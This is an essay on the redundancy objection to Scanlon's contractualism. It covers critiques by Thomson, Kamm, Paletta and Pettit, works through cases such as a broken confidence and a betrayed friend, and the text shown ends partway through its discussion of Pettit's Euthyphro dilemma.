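# The redundancy objection to Scanlon's contractualism: does unjustifiability make acts wrong, or do the underlying harms?

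## What Scanlon's contractualism claims and where the objection applies

Contractualism, in the narrow sense moral philosophers now use, is a theory of right and wrong that T. M. Scanlon sketched in a 1982 essay and developed in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Its central idea is that an act is wrong when the agent could not justify it to the people it affects. The theory covers only the part of morality that concerns what people owe one another. Scanlon grants that cruelty to animals, for example, can be morally objectionable for reasons the theory does not supply.

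The redundancy objection is that Scanlon's theory adds an unnecessary step to the explanation of why acts are wrong. Anyone could reject a principle that permitted torture, because torture is agonising and cruel. But critics say the agony and cruelty already make torture wrong, so its unjustifiability adds nothing to the explanation. Judith Jarvis Thomson raised this objection in 1990, and Jussi Suikkanen (2005), in *Contractualist Replies to the Redundancy Objections*, counted seventeen philosophers who had made similar objections in the few years since Scanlon's book came out. They did not all mean the same thing by it, which is a good part of why the debate is hard to follow.

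### The formula

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* quotes Scanlon's statement of the view from page 153 of his 1998 book. On this view, an act is wrong if any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject forbids it. The principles are meant to govern how people in general behave, and the question is whether anyone could reasonably refuse them as the terms of an "informed, unforced, general agreement".

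Scanlon's contractualism does not require anyone to have actually agreed to anything. As Suikkanen points out in *Contractualism*, some people are so modest or self-sacrificing that they put up with bad treatment, and a theory based on what they actually accept would count that treatment as right. For Scanlon, it is enough that they could reasonably object, even though they don't. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) somewhat regrets calling the theory "contractualism" because the name suggests that morality rests on an agreement, actual or hypothetical. He thinks it rests on facts about the reasons people have to accept or reject principles.

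A person can reasonably reject a principle when their objection to it is stronger than anyone's objection to some alternative. Scanlon does not intend "reasonable" as moral praise. He compares it with belief, where calling someone unreasonable for refusing to believe what the evidence clearly supports does not accuse them of a moral failing. What is reasonable depends on the relevant considerations, which for moral principles are how living under the principle would affect a person's own life and the competing reasons other people have because of how it would affect theirs.

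### Testing a broken confidence

Ana tells Ben that she is ill and asks him to keep it to himself, and he agrees. A week later a mutual friend asks why Ana keeps cancelling plans. Ben could change the subject, but that would be tiresome, so he tells the friend that Ana is ill.

We can test whether Ben acted wrongly by starting from a principle that would have permitted what he did. For Scanlon, a principle is a claim that certain considerations are good enough reasons for acting in a certain way under certain conditions. Ben's principle would be that if you have agreed to keep something private, the inconvenience of staying silent is reason enough to disclose it. The obvious rival principle is that inconvenience is never reason enough, though the person who confided in you may release you from the duty and someone else's grave need may override it. In Suikkanen's terms, the first is a permitting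 rule and the second is a forbidding rule.

To compare the rules, we imagine people generally accepting each one, acting on it, and knowing that others do too. Under the permitting rule, some people who confide in friends would have their illnesses and debts disclosed to others, a few of them repeatedly. Everyone, including people whose friends never talk, would also lose the ability to count on a promise of secrecy, so many would stop confiding and go without advice they might have had. They would lack what Scanlon, borrowing John Stuart Mill's word, calls "security", the justified confidence that certain things will not happen to them. Security is one of his main reasons for testing principles rather than single acts. Another is that burdens too slight to matter on one occasion can accumulate and weigh heavily on a single life when a principle allows or demands them repeatedly.

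The forbidding rule also burdens people in Ben's position, who must sit through awkward conversations, perhaps many over the years. But unlike people in Ana's position, they can avoid the burden by declining to promise secrecy. Scanlon makes the same argument about promises in general, that anyone who finds the duty burdensome could have avoided it by giving no assurance.

What remains is to compare the strongest objection on each side. Someone living under the permitting rule can say, "I can't tell anyone that I am ill without risking exposure." Someone living under the forbidding rule can say, "I have to be evasive at dinner, having volunteered for it." The complaint about exposure is plainly stronger. Someone could therefore reasonably reject the permitting rule, while no one could reasonably reject the forbidding rule in its favour, and Ben acted wrongly. (Strictly, the comparison runs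 over whole sets of principles and every available alternative. Two rules are enough to show the machinery.)

The complaints in this comparison are generic reasons, which people have because of their situation under a principle, whatever their particular tastes. Scanlon's examples include bodily injury and the inability to rely on other people's assurances. Ana may not care much who knows, and Ben may be unusually bad at evasion, but these facts do not affect the test because it concerns a principle for everyone, which has to be assessed without knowing who will be a confider and who a confidant.

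The same procedure produces exceptions. Suppose Ana's illness is contagious and she is about to visit someone whom it could kill. That person could reasonably reject a rule of absolute secrecy. But it would be just as reasonable to reject a rule that lets Ben speak whenever a third party would gain slightly more than Ana would lose, because no one could rely on assurances given under it. Scanlon considers these two extremes for promises and concludes that the defensible principle lies between them, as a schema that leaves open how serious the competing need must be. He does not think anyone can state the exception more exactly in the abstract. Applying the test therefore still requires judgment, and critics will ask what guides that judgment.

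The verdict on Ben would stand even if the friend were discreet and Ana never found out, because it rests on an objection to living under a principle and does not depend on his act having hurt anyone. A critic who thinks the test is redundant therefore can't explain the wrongness by the harm Ben did, since there may be none. The critic's most natural alternative is to say that he betrayed Ana.

### Which objections count

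Scanlon limits the objections people may raise to a principle. Two of these limits matter here. Derek Parfit, who urged Scanlon to drop both, gave them their usual names.

Under the individualist restriction, each objection must come from a single person, and people may not add their objections together. If Ana's news gives forty acquaintances a few minutes' entertainment each, they cannot pool their amusement to object to the forbidding rule. Each can appeal only to their own few minutes' entertainment, which is a very weak objection. Ana's sister may object that Ana's distress upsets her, but as Suikkanen notes, an objection of this sort is usually weaker than that of the person who suffers in the first place.

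In 1998 Scanlon compared objections strictly one against one, which caused trouble in cases where a rescuer can save either a few people or many. He now lets the reasons of many people add up against someone's rejecting a principle, but the ground for rejecting it must still be one person's own reason.

Under the impersonalist restriction, the impersonal badness of an outcome is not itself a ground for rejecting a principle. Someone may reject the permitting rule because they would have no one to confide in, but not because a world with so little trust is a worse world. Similarly, a person at the bottom of a society with great inequality of wealth can object to what living there does to them, but not on the ground that the inequality is a bad state of affairs.

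Philosophers describe this contrast as one between agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons. An agent-relative reason is one whose statement refers back to the person who has it, such as "it would expose my illness". An agent-neutral reason is one that anyone has, and its statement contains no such reference, as in "it would reduce the number of people whose illnesses get exposed". Suikkanen, who takes his definition from Michael Ridge, argues that Scanlon's restrictions admit only agent-relative objections, and that this defeats some versions of the redundancy charge. Critics had suggested that people would reject principles for failing to maximise the general good, but Scanlon's restrictions exclude that objection. Suikkanen is right about this, but the critics mostly have in mind objections like "It would be cruel to me", which are fully agent-relative.

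Ana's reasons are easy to confuse with Ben's here. The restrictions govern objections to principles, but they don't settle what sort of reason Ben has for keeping quiet when the friend asks. His reason might be that telling would hurt Ana, which anyone would have reason to prevent, or that he gave her his word, which is a reason only he has.

### Limits on what one may do for a better outcome

Consequentialism is the view that the right option is the one that best promotes value, where outcomes are ranked from a neutral standpoint. Utilitarianism, its most familiar version, counts only well-being as valuable, but other versions may also count broken confidences as bad in themselves. A side constraint limits what an agent may do, even when violating it would lead to fewer violations overall.

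The two views disagree in cases like this one. A gossip is about to reveal five people's secrets, and Ben can stop her only by telling her Ana's. A consequentialist who thinks all six disclosures equally bad, and sees no other difference in the results, will say that Ben should tell her, since one disclosure is better than five. Someone who treats confidences as side constraints will say that Ben must keep Ana's secret, and that the gossip is responsible for what she reveals.

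Many people expect contractualism to support side constraints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits it with making room for prohibitions that hold even when breaking them would do a great deal of good in total. Suikkanen attributes this support to the demand for personal objections, which stops small benefits to many people from justifying a heavy burden on one. But the benefits in the gossip's case are not small, because each of the five stands to lose exactly what Ana would lose. In his later book, Suikkanen lists this as an objection to the theory, using Thomson's example of a surgeon who could kill one healthy person and use the organs to save five patients. The healthy person can object that he would die, but so can each of the five. If only those losses are compared, the objections are equally strong, and on Scanlon's revised rules the five deaths would even be added together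 and weighed against the one.

Security could break the tie, because everyone who might confide in a friend has reason to want an assurance that doesn't lapse as soon as someone can gain by breaking it. Scanlon has argued similarly that prospective patients could reasonably reject a principle that let doctors withhold treatment from one of them in order to use that patient's organs. If the argument works, the constraint comes from the general effects of living under a principle and depends little on the ban on pooling complaints.

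### The two tasks

Scanlon wants his theory to answer two questions, which he calls the questions of content and acceptance. The question of content is what people are thinking about when they think about right and wrong, and a full answer explains what it is for an act to be wrong. Even an accurate list of wrong acts would not be enough, because it might only record the prohibitions that a society has instilled in its members. The question of acceptance is why anyone should treat moral standards as normally overriding when deciding what to do and what to demand of others.

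An answer about acceptance can fail in two opposite ways, which Suikkanen calls "Prichard's dilemma" after the Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard. If Ben asks why he should avoid wrong acts, he learns nothing from "because they are wrong", and "because people will shun you" gives him a selfish reason, not the kind a decent person acts on. Scanlon answers that people have good reason to live with others on terms that everyone could justify to everyone else, a relation he calls mutual recognition. On content, he went as far as identifying wrongness with unjustifiability in his 1998 book, though he later wished he had described the theory differently.

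A theory could succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the other, so critics who say that unjustifiability "adds nothing" need to specify what it adds nothing to.

### Three charges under one name

The charge of explanatory redundancy concerns what makes acts wrong. In a 1999 review, Simon Blackburn asked why, if people can reject a set of principles because they lead to vast inequalities of wealth, the inequality itself isn't what is wrong with them. Ben gave Ana his word and then exposed what she wanted hidden. Those facts explain why people could reject a rule permitting this, and it is hard to see why they shouldn't explain the wrongness directly. If the charge is right, unjustifiability plays no part in making an act wrong and is at best a reliable sign that it is, though the test could still sort right acts from wrong ones perfectly well.

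The paper *Generic Moral Grounding* (2020) describes a dilemma that this charge creates. If a principle covers only the cases where the underlying considerations apply, it seems to explain nothing that they don't already explain. Theories like Scanlon's avoid this problem with principles that cover more cases, but those principles then seem to cover too much, since the generic reasons behind them apply in only some of the cases. They don't apply, for example, in the version of Ben's betrayal where Ana doesn't care who knows. A contractualist has to say why a reason that people in her position generally have should still count when she herself lacks it. Scanlon's appeal to security is one answer, and it is more convincing for confidences, where everyone gains from a firm rule, than for a rule without that benefit.

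Nicholas Southwood makes a related objection, that reasons are more basic than rejectability in Scanlon's theory and so are what really ground wrongness. Scanlon would probably accept that reasons are more basic, since he calls claims about them the bedrock of his view, though he adds that "shifting sand" might be the better phrase. But even if unjustifiability depends on something deeper, it may still help explain why acts are wrong.

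Motivational redundancy is about the agent's reasons. Even before he thinks about principles, Ben has reason to keep quiet, because speaking would hurt Ana and break his promise. The critic doubts that being unable to justify himself to her gives him any further reason. If the critic is right, Scanlon's theory has no distinctive answer to the question of acceptance, although it might still be correct about which acts are wrong and what their wrongness consists in. Conversely, someone could think that the wish to justify oneself to others is a weighty motive but deny that unjustifiability explains why anything is wrong.

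The third charge is that the test is circular because it presupposes the moral beliefs it is supposed to explain. In its simplest form, the charge is that people reject principles because they permit wrong acts, so they must know which acts are wrong before they can apply the test. Scanlon blocks this by not allowing an act's wrongness to count as an objection to a principle that permits it. Suikkanen calls this the deontic restriction and argues that any account of wrongness must include it to explain anything.

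The subtler form, which Brad Hooker has pressed, is harder to answer. Someone has to judge that exposure is a weightier complaint than awkwardness at dinner. If we judge it so only because we already believe that confidences are binding, we are using a moral conviction to weigh the complaints. In that case, the test cannot justify that conviction or settle a dispute between people who started with different ones.

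Scanlon replies that a judgment about whether a reason is sufficient is normative without being a judgment of right and wrong. That seems fair for many comparisons, since one needs no moral theory to see that a day of pain is worse than a minute of it. He also says that treating like reasons of different people as equally important may well be a moral condition, but a harmless one. Appealing to rights at this stage would be fatal, since the theory is supposed to explain why rights matter. But he admits that whether an interest is even relevant to a given decision is "broadly speaking a moral question", and that this weakens the theory's power to explain morality in other terms. The charge of circularity therefore keeps some force in the unclear cases where one would most like the test to help.

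Answering the charge of circularity also makes the charge of explanatory redundancy harder to answer, and vice versa. To avoid circularity, a contractualist will describe the objections in terms with as little moral content as possible, such as pain, exposure, or the loss of control over one's body. The plainer these facts are, the easier it is for a critic to ask why they don't make the act wrong by themselves. If the contractualist describes the objections instead as cruelty and betrayal, Hooker's worry about circularity returns.

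### Why redundancy does not lead straight to consequentialism

Even if the charge of explanatory redundancy succeeds completely, and the facts beneath unjustifiability fully explain why acts are wrong, it doesn't follow that morality is about promoting good outcomes and preventing bad ones. Without Scanlon's test, it is still true that Ben gave Ana his word, that she relied on it, and that he broke it because keeping it was a nuisance. Someone who thinks that betrayal makes an act wrong, whether or not it fails the test, can still hold that Ben may not betray Ana to stop the gossip from betraying five others. Unfairness can work in the same way. A person may object to a rule for singling them out by race even when a random rule would have burdened them just as much.

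The redundancy objection does not establish consequentialism, because it does not show that features like betrayal matter only as things to minimize, whoever commits them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves room for this view when it distinguishes two critics of contractualism: a utilitarian who thinks that morality is fundamentally about suffering, and a pluralist who thinks that some moral reasons rest on justifiability and others directly on suffering or pleasure. A pluralist could also hold that some moral reasons rest directly on betrayal.

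W. D. Ross defended a well-known position of this sort in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He held that there are several basic duties, including fidelity to promises, and that each settles what to do unless another morally significant feature of the act stands in the way. When duties conflict, one has to judge which is more pressing. On this view the duty of fidelity is not a means of producing good results, and it needs no further justification in terms of what people could reject. Scanlon regards Ross's view as close to his own and agrees with much of what Ross says about promising, but they disagree about how to resolve conflicts. Ross would weigh Ben's duty of fidelity against his duty to help someone in need. Scanlon asks whether people have sufficient reason to reject a principle of fidelity that makes an exception for such a need, and he thinks this is a clearer way to get from a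 basic duty to a verdict. Scanlon also challenges anyone who treats a moral entitlement, such as a person's claim to keep their own organs, as a plain fact that doesn't depend on the strength of people's personal reasons. He asks why those who lose by the entitlement should accept it as a justification. Someone who loses by Ben's silence could ask the same about a duty of fidelity that needs no further support.

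## The view that cruelty or harm makes the act wrong and unjustifiability adds nothing

A utilitarian can accept Scanlon's formula, since anyone who thinks that acts are right when they produce the greatest happiness will presumably also think that no reasonable person could reject a principle requiring such acts. According to Liao's review, *What we owe to each other by T. M. Scanlon*, Scanlon acknowledges this and replies that justification to others is "basic" in his theory. A utilitarian thinks that acts are justifiable because of whatever makes them right, whereas Scanlon explains rightness by justifiability. Thomson and the critics who followed her reject this order of explanation, but they can still agree with him about which acts are wrong.

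### Thomson's footnote

Thomson (1990) raised the objection in a footnote to *The Realm of Rights*. The accompanying passage distinguishes object-level moral judgments, such as "Capital punishment is wrong", from explanatory ones, such as that capital punishment is wrong because it is the intentional killing of people who threaten no one. Two people may agree on all object-level judgments and still disagree about the explanatory ones. Thomson puts explanatory judgments at the centre of any moral theory, since we want to know what makes our moral beliefs true as well as which of them are true. We want to know what makes them true even when they could not have been false, as in her example that one ought not to torture babies to death for fun.

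The distinction lets her grant that Scanlon's principle, taken as an object-level judgment, is arguably a necessary truth, while doubting the explanation that comes with it. She writes that "I cannot bring myself to believe" that torturing babies for fun is wrong because rules that no one could reasonably reject would disallow it. Her impression is that "explanation goes in the opposite direction", with the patent wrongness of the conduct explaining why people would agree to disallow it.

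This is a very short argument, closer to a report of what Thomson finds believable about one case. But she chose the case well. The words "for fun" rule out almost anything someone might say in the torturer's defense, and a baby can't have provoked the treatment or agreed to it. That leaves only what the torturer does to the baby, and why. It is hard to believe that the wrongness of this depends on a comparison between possible principles.

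Taken literally, though, the footnote is easy for Scanlon to answer. Thomson explains the agreement by the wrongfulness of the torture, but Scanlon does not let anyone cite an act's wrongness in objecting to a principle, so people applying his test would have to cite something else, such as the agony. The objection is much harder to answer if the critic explains the agreement by the agony or the cruelty instead. Suikkanen moves toward this version when he restates Thomson's example. He says that the torture is clearly cruel as well as wrong, and that this gives people a strong reason to reject any principle that authorises it. If cruelty is more than another name for wrongness, Scanlon's rule doesn't stop people from citing it.

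### Brutal killing and unequal wealth

Frances Kamm uses the example of brutal killing in "Owing, Justifying, and Rejecting", her 2002 review essay on Scanlon's book in *Mind*. Paletta (2014), in *The Structural Competence of Contractualism*, treats the example as making the same point as Thomson's. The brutality of the killing seems enough to determine that it is wrong, and it is also what someone would cite in rejecting a principle that allowed it. Comparing principles therefore seems to add nothing to the explanation of why the killing is wrong.

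Kamm also makes a broader complaint in her essay on Scanlon, about distinctions such as that between harming people and failing to help them. In *Intricate Ethics*, which reprints the essay, Kamm (2007) describes contractualism as a foundational theory that one could use to derive and justify such distinctions, whereas she relies heavily on cases. According to the book's review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, she shows "decisively" that Scanlon's theory presupposes such distinctions and so gives them no support.

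Thomson's surgeon shows how this could happen. If we say that the healthy person's objection is stronger than the five patients' because killing someone is worse than letting someone die, we have put the distinction into the test ourselves, so it is unsurprising that the result reflects it. Scanlon's appeal to security avoids this problem because it relies only on how people would fare under a principle. But it may not favour the healthy person. If one body can supply five patients, any of us is more likely to need an organ than to be the person the surgeon picks, so people who cared only about staying alive might prefer a rule that lets him operate. "Decisively" seems too strong while Scanlon still has this argument available, but the argument must succeed without relying on the distinction between killing and letting die.

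In his 1999 *New York Times* review, Simon Blackburn asks about vast inequalities of wealth. His question works less well as it stands, because the impersonalist restriction excludes objections to inequality as such. A critic has to put it in terms of individual lives and ask why, if people at the bottom object to being poor and subordinate beside great wealth, their subordination isn't what is wrong with the arrangement. That version is about as good as Kamm's. Suikkanen lists Colin McGinn, who also reviewed the book in 1999, among the critics who make something close to the circularity charge, that Scanlon relies on moral notions such as cruelty and unfairness which he ought to be explaining.

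### The argument in steps

With "F" standing for a feature such as cruelty, the argument runs:

1. People can reasonably reject a principle because it permits acts with feature F.
2. Acts with F are wrong in virtue of having F.
3. So the fact that people can reasonably reject the principle plays no part in making those acts wrong.

In general Scanlon can hardly deny premise 1. He thinks that people reject principles for reasons, and the reasons have to come from somewhere.

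Whether the conclusion follows depends on how we read premise 2. A city bans parking in front of fire hydrants because parked cars get in the way of the fire brigade. In one sense, parking there is illegal because it blocks the hydrant. But without the ban, parking there would be legal, even though the car would be just as much in the way. The obstruction makes parking illegal only by giving the city a reason to ban it. Similarly, a contractualist can say that cruelty makes an act wrong by giving people a reason to reject any principle that allows it. Premise 2 would then be true, but the conclusion would still be false.

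To reach the conclusion, the critic needs premise 2 to mean that F makes the act wrong by itself, without the help of any fact about what people could reject. The argument depends almost entirely on this strong reading, which Thomson's example is meant to support. Wrongness doesn't seem much like illegality. We can easily imagine parking by the hydrant becoming legal if the city repealed its ban. It is much harder to believe that torturing a baby for fun would be all right if people's reasons somehow turned out not to support rejecting a principle that allowed it.

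A contractualist will say that this could never happen, because the agony would always be a reason to reject the principle. Thomson may well agree, since she thinks Scanlon's principle could be a necessary truth. But if agony and rejectability go together in every possible case, we can't find out which one explains the wrongness by imagining a case with only one of them, so we have to judge the explanations directly. Most people will find "because it is agonising and cruel" a far more natural answer than anything about principles, and that counts in Thomson's favour. It is hard to say how much, because she herself holds that explanatory judgments are no more secure than the object-level judgments they connect, so our certainty that the torture is wrong does not make us equally certain of any account of why.

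### Whether one feature does both jobs

The argument also works only if the feature that gives people a reason to reject the principle is the one that makes the act wrong. This is more or less true in Thomson's example, but it may not be in the case Paletta uses to set out the dispute.

In Paletta's example, Cheater sleeps with the fiancé of his best friend, Betrayed. To decide whether this was wrong, Paletta considers the principle that people should be loyal to their friends. Cheater can object that the principle limits his freedom to pursue what he wants. Betrayed can object to doing without it, because close friendships are harder to form if friends may choose whether to be loyal, and being able to rely on friends is part of what makes friendship valuable. Betrayed's objection is far more serious, at least between friends, so no one could reasonably reject the principle, and Cheater acted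 wrongly. A critic will say that the disloyalty and the pain it caused already explain why the act was wrong.

But Betrayed objects to what would become of friendship if everyone were free to be disloyal, not to his own pain. A contractualist can therefore deny premise 1 for cases like this one, because the reason for rejecting the principle is not the feature that the critic thinks makes the act wrong.

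This answer seems to misidentify what makes the act wrong. Cheater has hurt his friend and betrayed his trust, and he seems to have acted wrongly because of that, whatever a general licence to be disloyal would do to other people's friendships. Liam Murphy gives a principled version of this objection. He argues that legislators can judge a rule by the effects it would have because enforcement and acceptance ensure that most people comply with it. In thinking about what is right, we have no reason to assume any particular level of acceptance, so Murphy concludes that the effects a principle would have if people did accept it are not morally relevant. A contractualist can reply that we imagine general acceptance to find out what people may ask of one another, which doesn't depend on predicting what they will do. This reply seems reasonable for friendship, where part of the wrong is that Cheater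 let down someone entitled to rely on him, but it seems far-fetched for torture.

Suikkanen defends contractualism against these critics by examining what "cruel" means. Bernard Williams called concepts like cruelty "thick" because they both describe an act and evaluate it. Suikkanen thinks that people applying Scanlon's test need only the descriptive part. They object to what a cruel act does, such as causing severe physical or psychological damage, and other people's reasons for wanting to be free to do it are hardly ever strong enough to justify it. On this account, someone who says that an act is wrong because it is cruel is already saying that no one could justify the damage, so the critics' explanation includes Scanlon's.

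This does not fit cruelty very well. A driver who cripples a pedestrian while reading a text message has caused severe damage that he can't justify, but he has been reckless rather than cruel. A teacher who enjoys humiliating a nervous pupil is cruel even if the pupil soon gets over it. Cruelty depends largely on someone's attitude to the suffering they cause, so the descriptive part would have to include that attitude. But then the critic can drop the word "cruelty", say that causing a baby agony for one's own amusement makes an act wrong, and ask again what unjustifiability adds.

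### When betraying a friend is permissible

Paletta's main reply targets the strong reading of premise 2. He considers a different principle, "betray friends when doing so prevents a terrorist attack". The friend can make the same complaint as before, because the betrayal is just as disloyal and hurts just as much. But the people whom the attack would kill have a much stronger complaint against a principle that forbids the betrayal, so the betrayal is presumably justifiable. Since the disloyalty and the pain remain, they can't have been enough to make the original betrayal wrong.

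This is convincing for disloyalty, and it also casts some doubt on the critics' choice of examples. Paletta points out that the objections to a principle allowing brutal killing are so strong that they prevail in nearly every case. The same is true of torture for fun. We hardly notice that we are comparing the objections with anything, so the brutality alone seems to make the act wrong.

A critic might then say that the whole list of objections, including how little Cheater can say in his own defence, makes his act wrong. Paletta answers that there can be objections to a principle that no one can reasonably reject. Saying that someone can reasonably reject it adds a claim that is not on the list, namely that the objections on one side are more significant than those on the other.

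This is true, but it may not help much. If I know how tall two people are, I also know which of them is taller. The comparison is a further fact in some thin sense, but it explains nothing that their heights don't. If each objection has a fixed weight, the result of comparing them looks like a further fact of the same kind.

Paletta has a reason to think that the weights are not fixed. Being reasonable, as he understands Scanlon, means taking other people's interests into account, and this requires different things in different settings. It may be reasonable to reject a principle that lets a judge favour her family when she is on the bench but not when she is at home. So the fact that she favours her family doesn't by itself settle whether rejecting the principle is reasonable. But a critic can easily add the setting to the list of relevant facts. The judge holds a public office, and the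 people in her courtroom need her to be impartial. These are ordinary facts about what she does, and they seem relevant whether or not we ask who could reject the principle.

Paletta treats the redundancy objection as an internal challenge, which says that Scanlon's theory covertly depends on some non-contractualist standard, and he leaves the comparison with other theories for another occasion. When he argues that disloyalty and pain are not sufficient for wrongness, he means that they are not sufficient on a contractualist account. This does not answer Thomson, who thinks Scanlon's explanation is false, because a theory can be self-contained and still give false explanations. To answer her, contractualists have to show that their explanation is better than a rival one.

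### Weighing without asking what people could reject

W. D. Ross's theory is the obvious rival. In the original case, Ross would say that Cheater had a duty to be faithful to his friend and a duty not to hurt him, with only Cheater's own pleasure weighing against them. In the case of the terrorist attack, Cheater still has the duty to his friend, but the duty to protect the victims is more pressing. Ross thus reaches Paletta's verdicts without asking what principles anyone could reject. He also held that whether an act is one's duty all things considered depends on its whole nature, never on a single feature. He would therefore have accepted Paletta's observation that disloyalty doesn't settle the matter, without giving up any of his own view.

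The critic can amend premise 2 to say that acts with F are wrong in virtue of having F, provided that nothing weighty enough counts in their favour. The proviso needn't be part of what makes the act wrong. A match lights because someone strikes it, and although it wouldn't have lit if it had been wet, we don't usually say that its dryness lit it. Similarly, Cheater's act is wrong because it is a betrayal, and the absence of a terrorist attack is only a condition under which the betrayal makes it wrong. With this change, the argument survives Paletta's case. The change would also suit Thomson, who doubts that any single principle, or any set of three or six, governs all of morality.

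Scanlon relies on judgment to weigh reasons, although contractualists often complain that pluralists have no method for weighing duties and must do the same. Paletta quotes a 2009 article by Tamra Frei, which denies that Scanlon is a contractualist at all and argues that once we know which generic reasons conflict, the people in Scanlon's test must simply make an "intuitive judgment" about which is weightiest. Paletta accepts that they must rely on judgment and regards this as an advantage. If one fixed standard decided which objections were strongest, critics could say that the standard alone explained why acts are wrong. Philip Pettit suspects that there is such a standard.

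Robert Adams (2001) argues in *Scanlon's Contractualism* that we need judgment again when we apply the principles. On his reading, a principle for Scanlon combines the claim that considerations of some type weigh heavily against an act with an understanding of the point of treating them that way. "Keep your promises" in this sense can't disallow anything directly, because the possible exceptions are endlessly varied. Only a judgment that weighs all the relevant principles can do that. So even after Cheater has established that no one could reasonably reject a principle of loyalty, he still has to weigh loyalty against whatever else is at stake, much as someone who follows Ross would.

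Many considerations count decisively against an act without making it wrong. If I spend my only free afternoon on a film that I know to be dull, the balance of reasons is against me, but I have wronged no one. The contractualist seems to explain why acting against the balance of reasons is sometimes wrong and sometimes only foolish. The pluralist does not seem to, and so still has to explain the difference.

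Harmless free riding, which Adams discusses, is a good test of this view. Someone exempts himself from a rule because enough other people are following it to produce the benefits, so his exemption makes nobody worse off. Scanlon thinks that people can reject principles allowing this because it is unfair. But as Adams says, some unfairness is too slight to be worth forbidding, so unfairness can't be the whole explanation of why free riding is wrong. We also need to know when unfairness is serious enough to forbid. Adams suggests that Scanlon's best answer is that the free riding is so unfair that it is reasonable for us to require one another to live by principles that forbid it. This answer connects wrongness with what people can demand of each other, which a bare list of an act's features and their weights does not do.

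Adams is not satisfied with the answer he suggests, because he thinks that judging it reasonable to impose a requirement is so close to judging it right to impose one that neither judgment does much to explain the other. Ross could also reply that duties differ from other reasons to begin with. Ignoring a duty is wrong when it outweighs everything on the other side, whereas I have no duty to see one film rather than another. This reply explains the film case but assumes the idea of a duty that others can hold us to, which is what Scanlon hoped to explain.

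After this exchange, both sides can agree that features like disloyalty count against an act, that other considerations may outweigh them, and that there is no formula for weighing them. They still disagree about whether a betrayal is wrong simply because nothing outweighs its disloyalty, or only because people can require loyalty of one another. The answer may differ from one wrong to another. In Thomson's example, the baby's agony seems enough by itself to make the act wrong. But harmless free riding leaves nobody worse off, and it is hard to explain why it is wrong without saying that the free rider claims an exemption he could not justify to the people who follow the rule.

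## Pettit's view that justifiability points to a deeper pattern of value

Thomson and Kamm ask what makes a single act wrong. In *Two Construals of Scanlon's Contractualism*, Philip Pettit (2000) asks instead what all right acts have in common. Scanlon's answer in 1998 was that no one could reasonably object to them, and that rightness, in the sense that concerns what we owe to others, consists in nothing more. Pettit, a consequentialist, replies with a dilemma. If right acts share some further feature that explains why no one could reasonably object to them, contractualism isn't the deepest account of rightness. If they share no such feature, it is hard to see why these acts in particular should be safe from objection.

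Pettit had earlier offered a quicker argument, that the principles that survived people's objections would be those that best served impersonal values such as happiness. In *Can Contract Theory Ground Morality?*, Pettit (2006) accepts that the impersonalist restriction blocks this argument. Under this restriction, impersonal values still matter, but only through their place in someone's life. For example, a person might reject a principle that permits cruelty to animals because she would have to live as if their pain were no concern of hers.

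Pettit also drops the objection that Scanlon's principles suit only a world in which everyone complies with them. Such principles can fail in the actual world, where a lone pacifist among violent people, for example, may make the violence worse. Pettit had asked what a duty of mutual aid requires if only one rich person is willing to give, and Scanlon replied that this person must still help, provided the burden isn't too great. Pettit takes this and similar remarks to show that Scanlon's principles are meant for the world as it is. The dilemma of 2000 doesn't depend on either of the objections he gave up.

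### Looking red and being red

We expect a right act to be one that we would want to do if our wills were strong enough, and that we would prescribe to anyone in the same situation. We also expect it to be fair or kind or for the best, and to be something that a virtuous person might choose and that we could justify to others. On Pettit's account, theories of rightness differ over which of these expectations they treat as basic. Consequentialists begin with what is for the best, while Scanlon begins with justifiability, holding that an act is right if and only if the agent could justify it to each other person.

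Scanlon's claim connecting rightness with justifiability might be no more than a useful generalisation, like the claim that something is red if and only if it is the colour of a ripe tomato. We could use a tomato to check whether a thing is red, but nobody needs to know about tomatoes to understand the word "red". Scanlon means more than that. He thinks we can find the connection between rightness and justifiability by reflection, whereas people had to investigate gold to learn what it is.

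A closer comparison is the claim that something is red if and only if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions. Anyone who has mastered the word "red" can see that this is true, but it leaves open what redness is. Redness is most likely a physical property, such as a disposition to reflect certain wavelengths of light, and we identify it by how it makes things look. On what Pettit calls the purely semantic construal of contractualism, justifiability guides our use of the word "right" in the same way, and right acts have some further nature that makes them justifiable.

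On what Pettit calls the semantic-cum-substantive construal (the substantive construal, for short), justifiability guides our use of the word "right" and is also all that right acts have in common. On this model, being red would consist only in looking red. That is hard to believe, so Pettit illustrates the idea with "U" and "non-U", the labels for upper-class and other manners that Nancy Mitford popularised. Cloth napkins were U and paper ones non-U, and it was U to say "lavatory" but not "bathroom". Whenever the middle classes learned what was U, fashionable Londoners changed their habits. Being U consisted only in having the approval of fashionable Londoners, whatever their reasons, and no hidden quality of napkins or words explained what was U at a given moment.

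### Hare's two theories

R. M. Hare held a view with the structure of the semantic construal. He thought that we call an act right when we are willing to prescribe it to anyone in that situation, whichever position we might occupy in it. Because prescribing an act from every position requires us to take account of the preferences of everyone it affects, Hare argued that we could prescribe only the acts that best satisfy those preferences overall. So he had a theory about the test for calling an act right, which Pettit calls "upstream", and a utilitarian theory "downstream" about which acts pass it.

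If contractualism is an upstream theory, it too needs a further theory about the acts that pass its test. Pettit compares it to John the Baptist, who announced the coming of someone greater. Scanlon could still be right about how we recognise right acts, and perhaps about why they attract us, but he would not have explained what rightness is.

Pettit thinks philosophers need to say what right acts have in common, even if they can say that redness is whatever makes things look red and leave the rest to physics. His reason is that we don't detect justifiability in the way we detect red. Seeing red is a simple sensation, which someone can have without having the concept of red, so its cause may be unknown to the people who have it. But nobody simply sees that an act is justifiable. To work out whether he could defend telling Ana's secret, Ben has to think about whether telling would be fair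 or kind and whether she would resent it. Whatever right acts have in common must therefore show up in such considerations, and philosophers can look for it by reflecting on how people use them.

This reply is convincing. If justifiability merely tracks rightness, then there is more to find out about rightness, and the task can't be left to another science. Scanlon's more ambitious claim needs the substantive construal.

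### The sieve and the *Euthyphro*

Suppose Ben keeps Ana's secret, and a judge gives a fair hearing to a man she dislikes. No one could reasonably object to either act, and surely this is because of what the acts are like. But on the substantive construal, Scanlon can't say that a shared feature explains this, since that feature would then be a better candidate for what rightness is. He can say only that one act passes the test because it is loyal and the other because it is fair.

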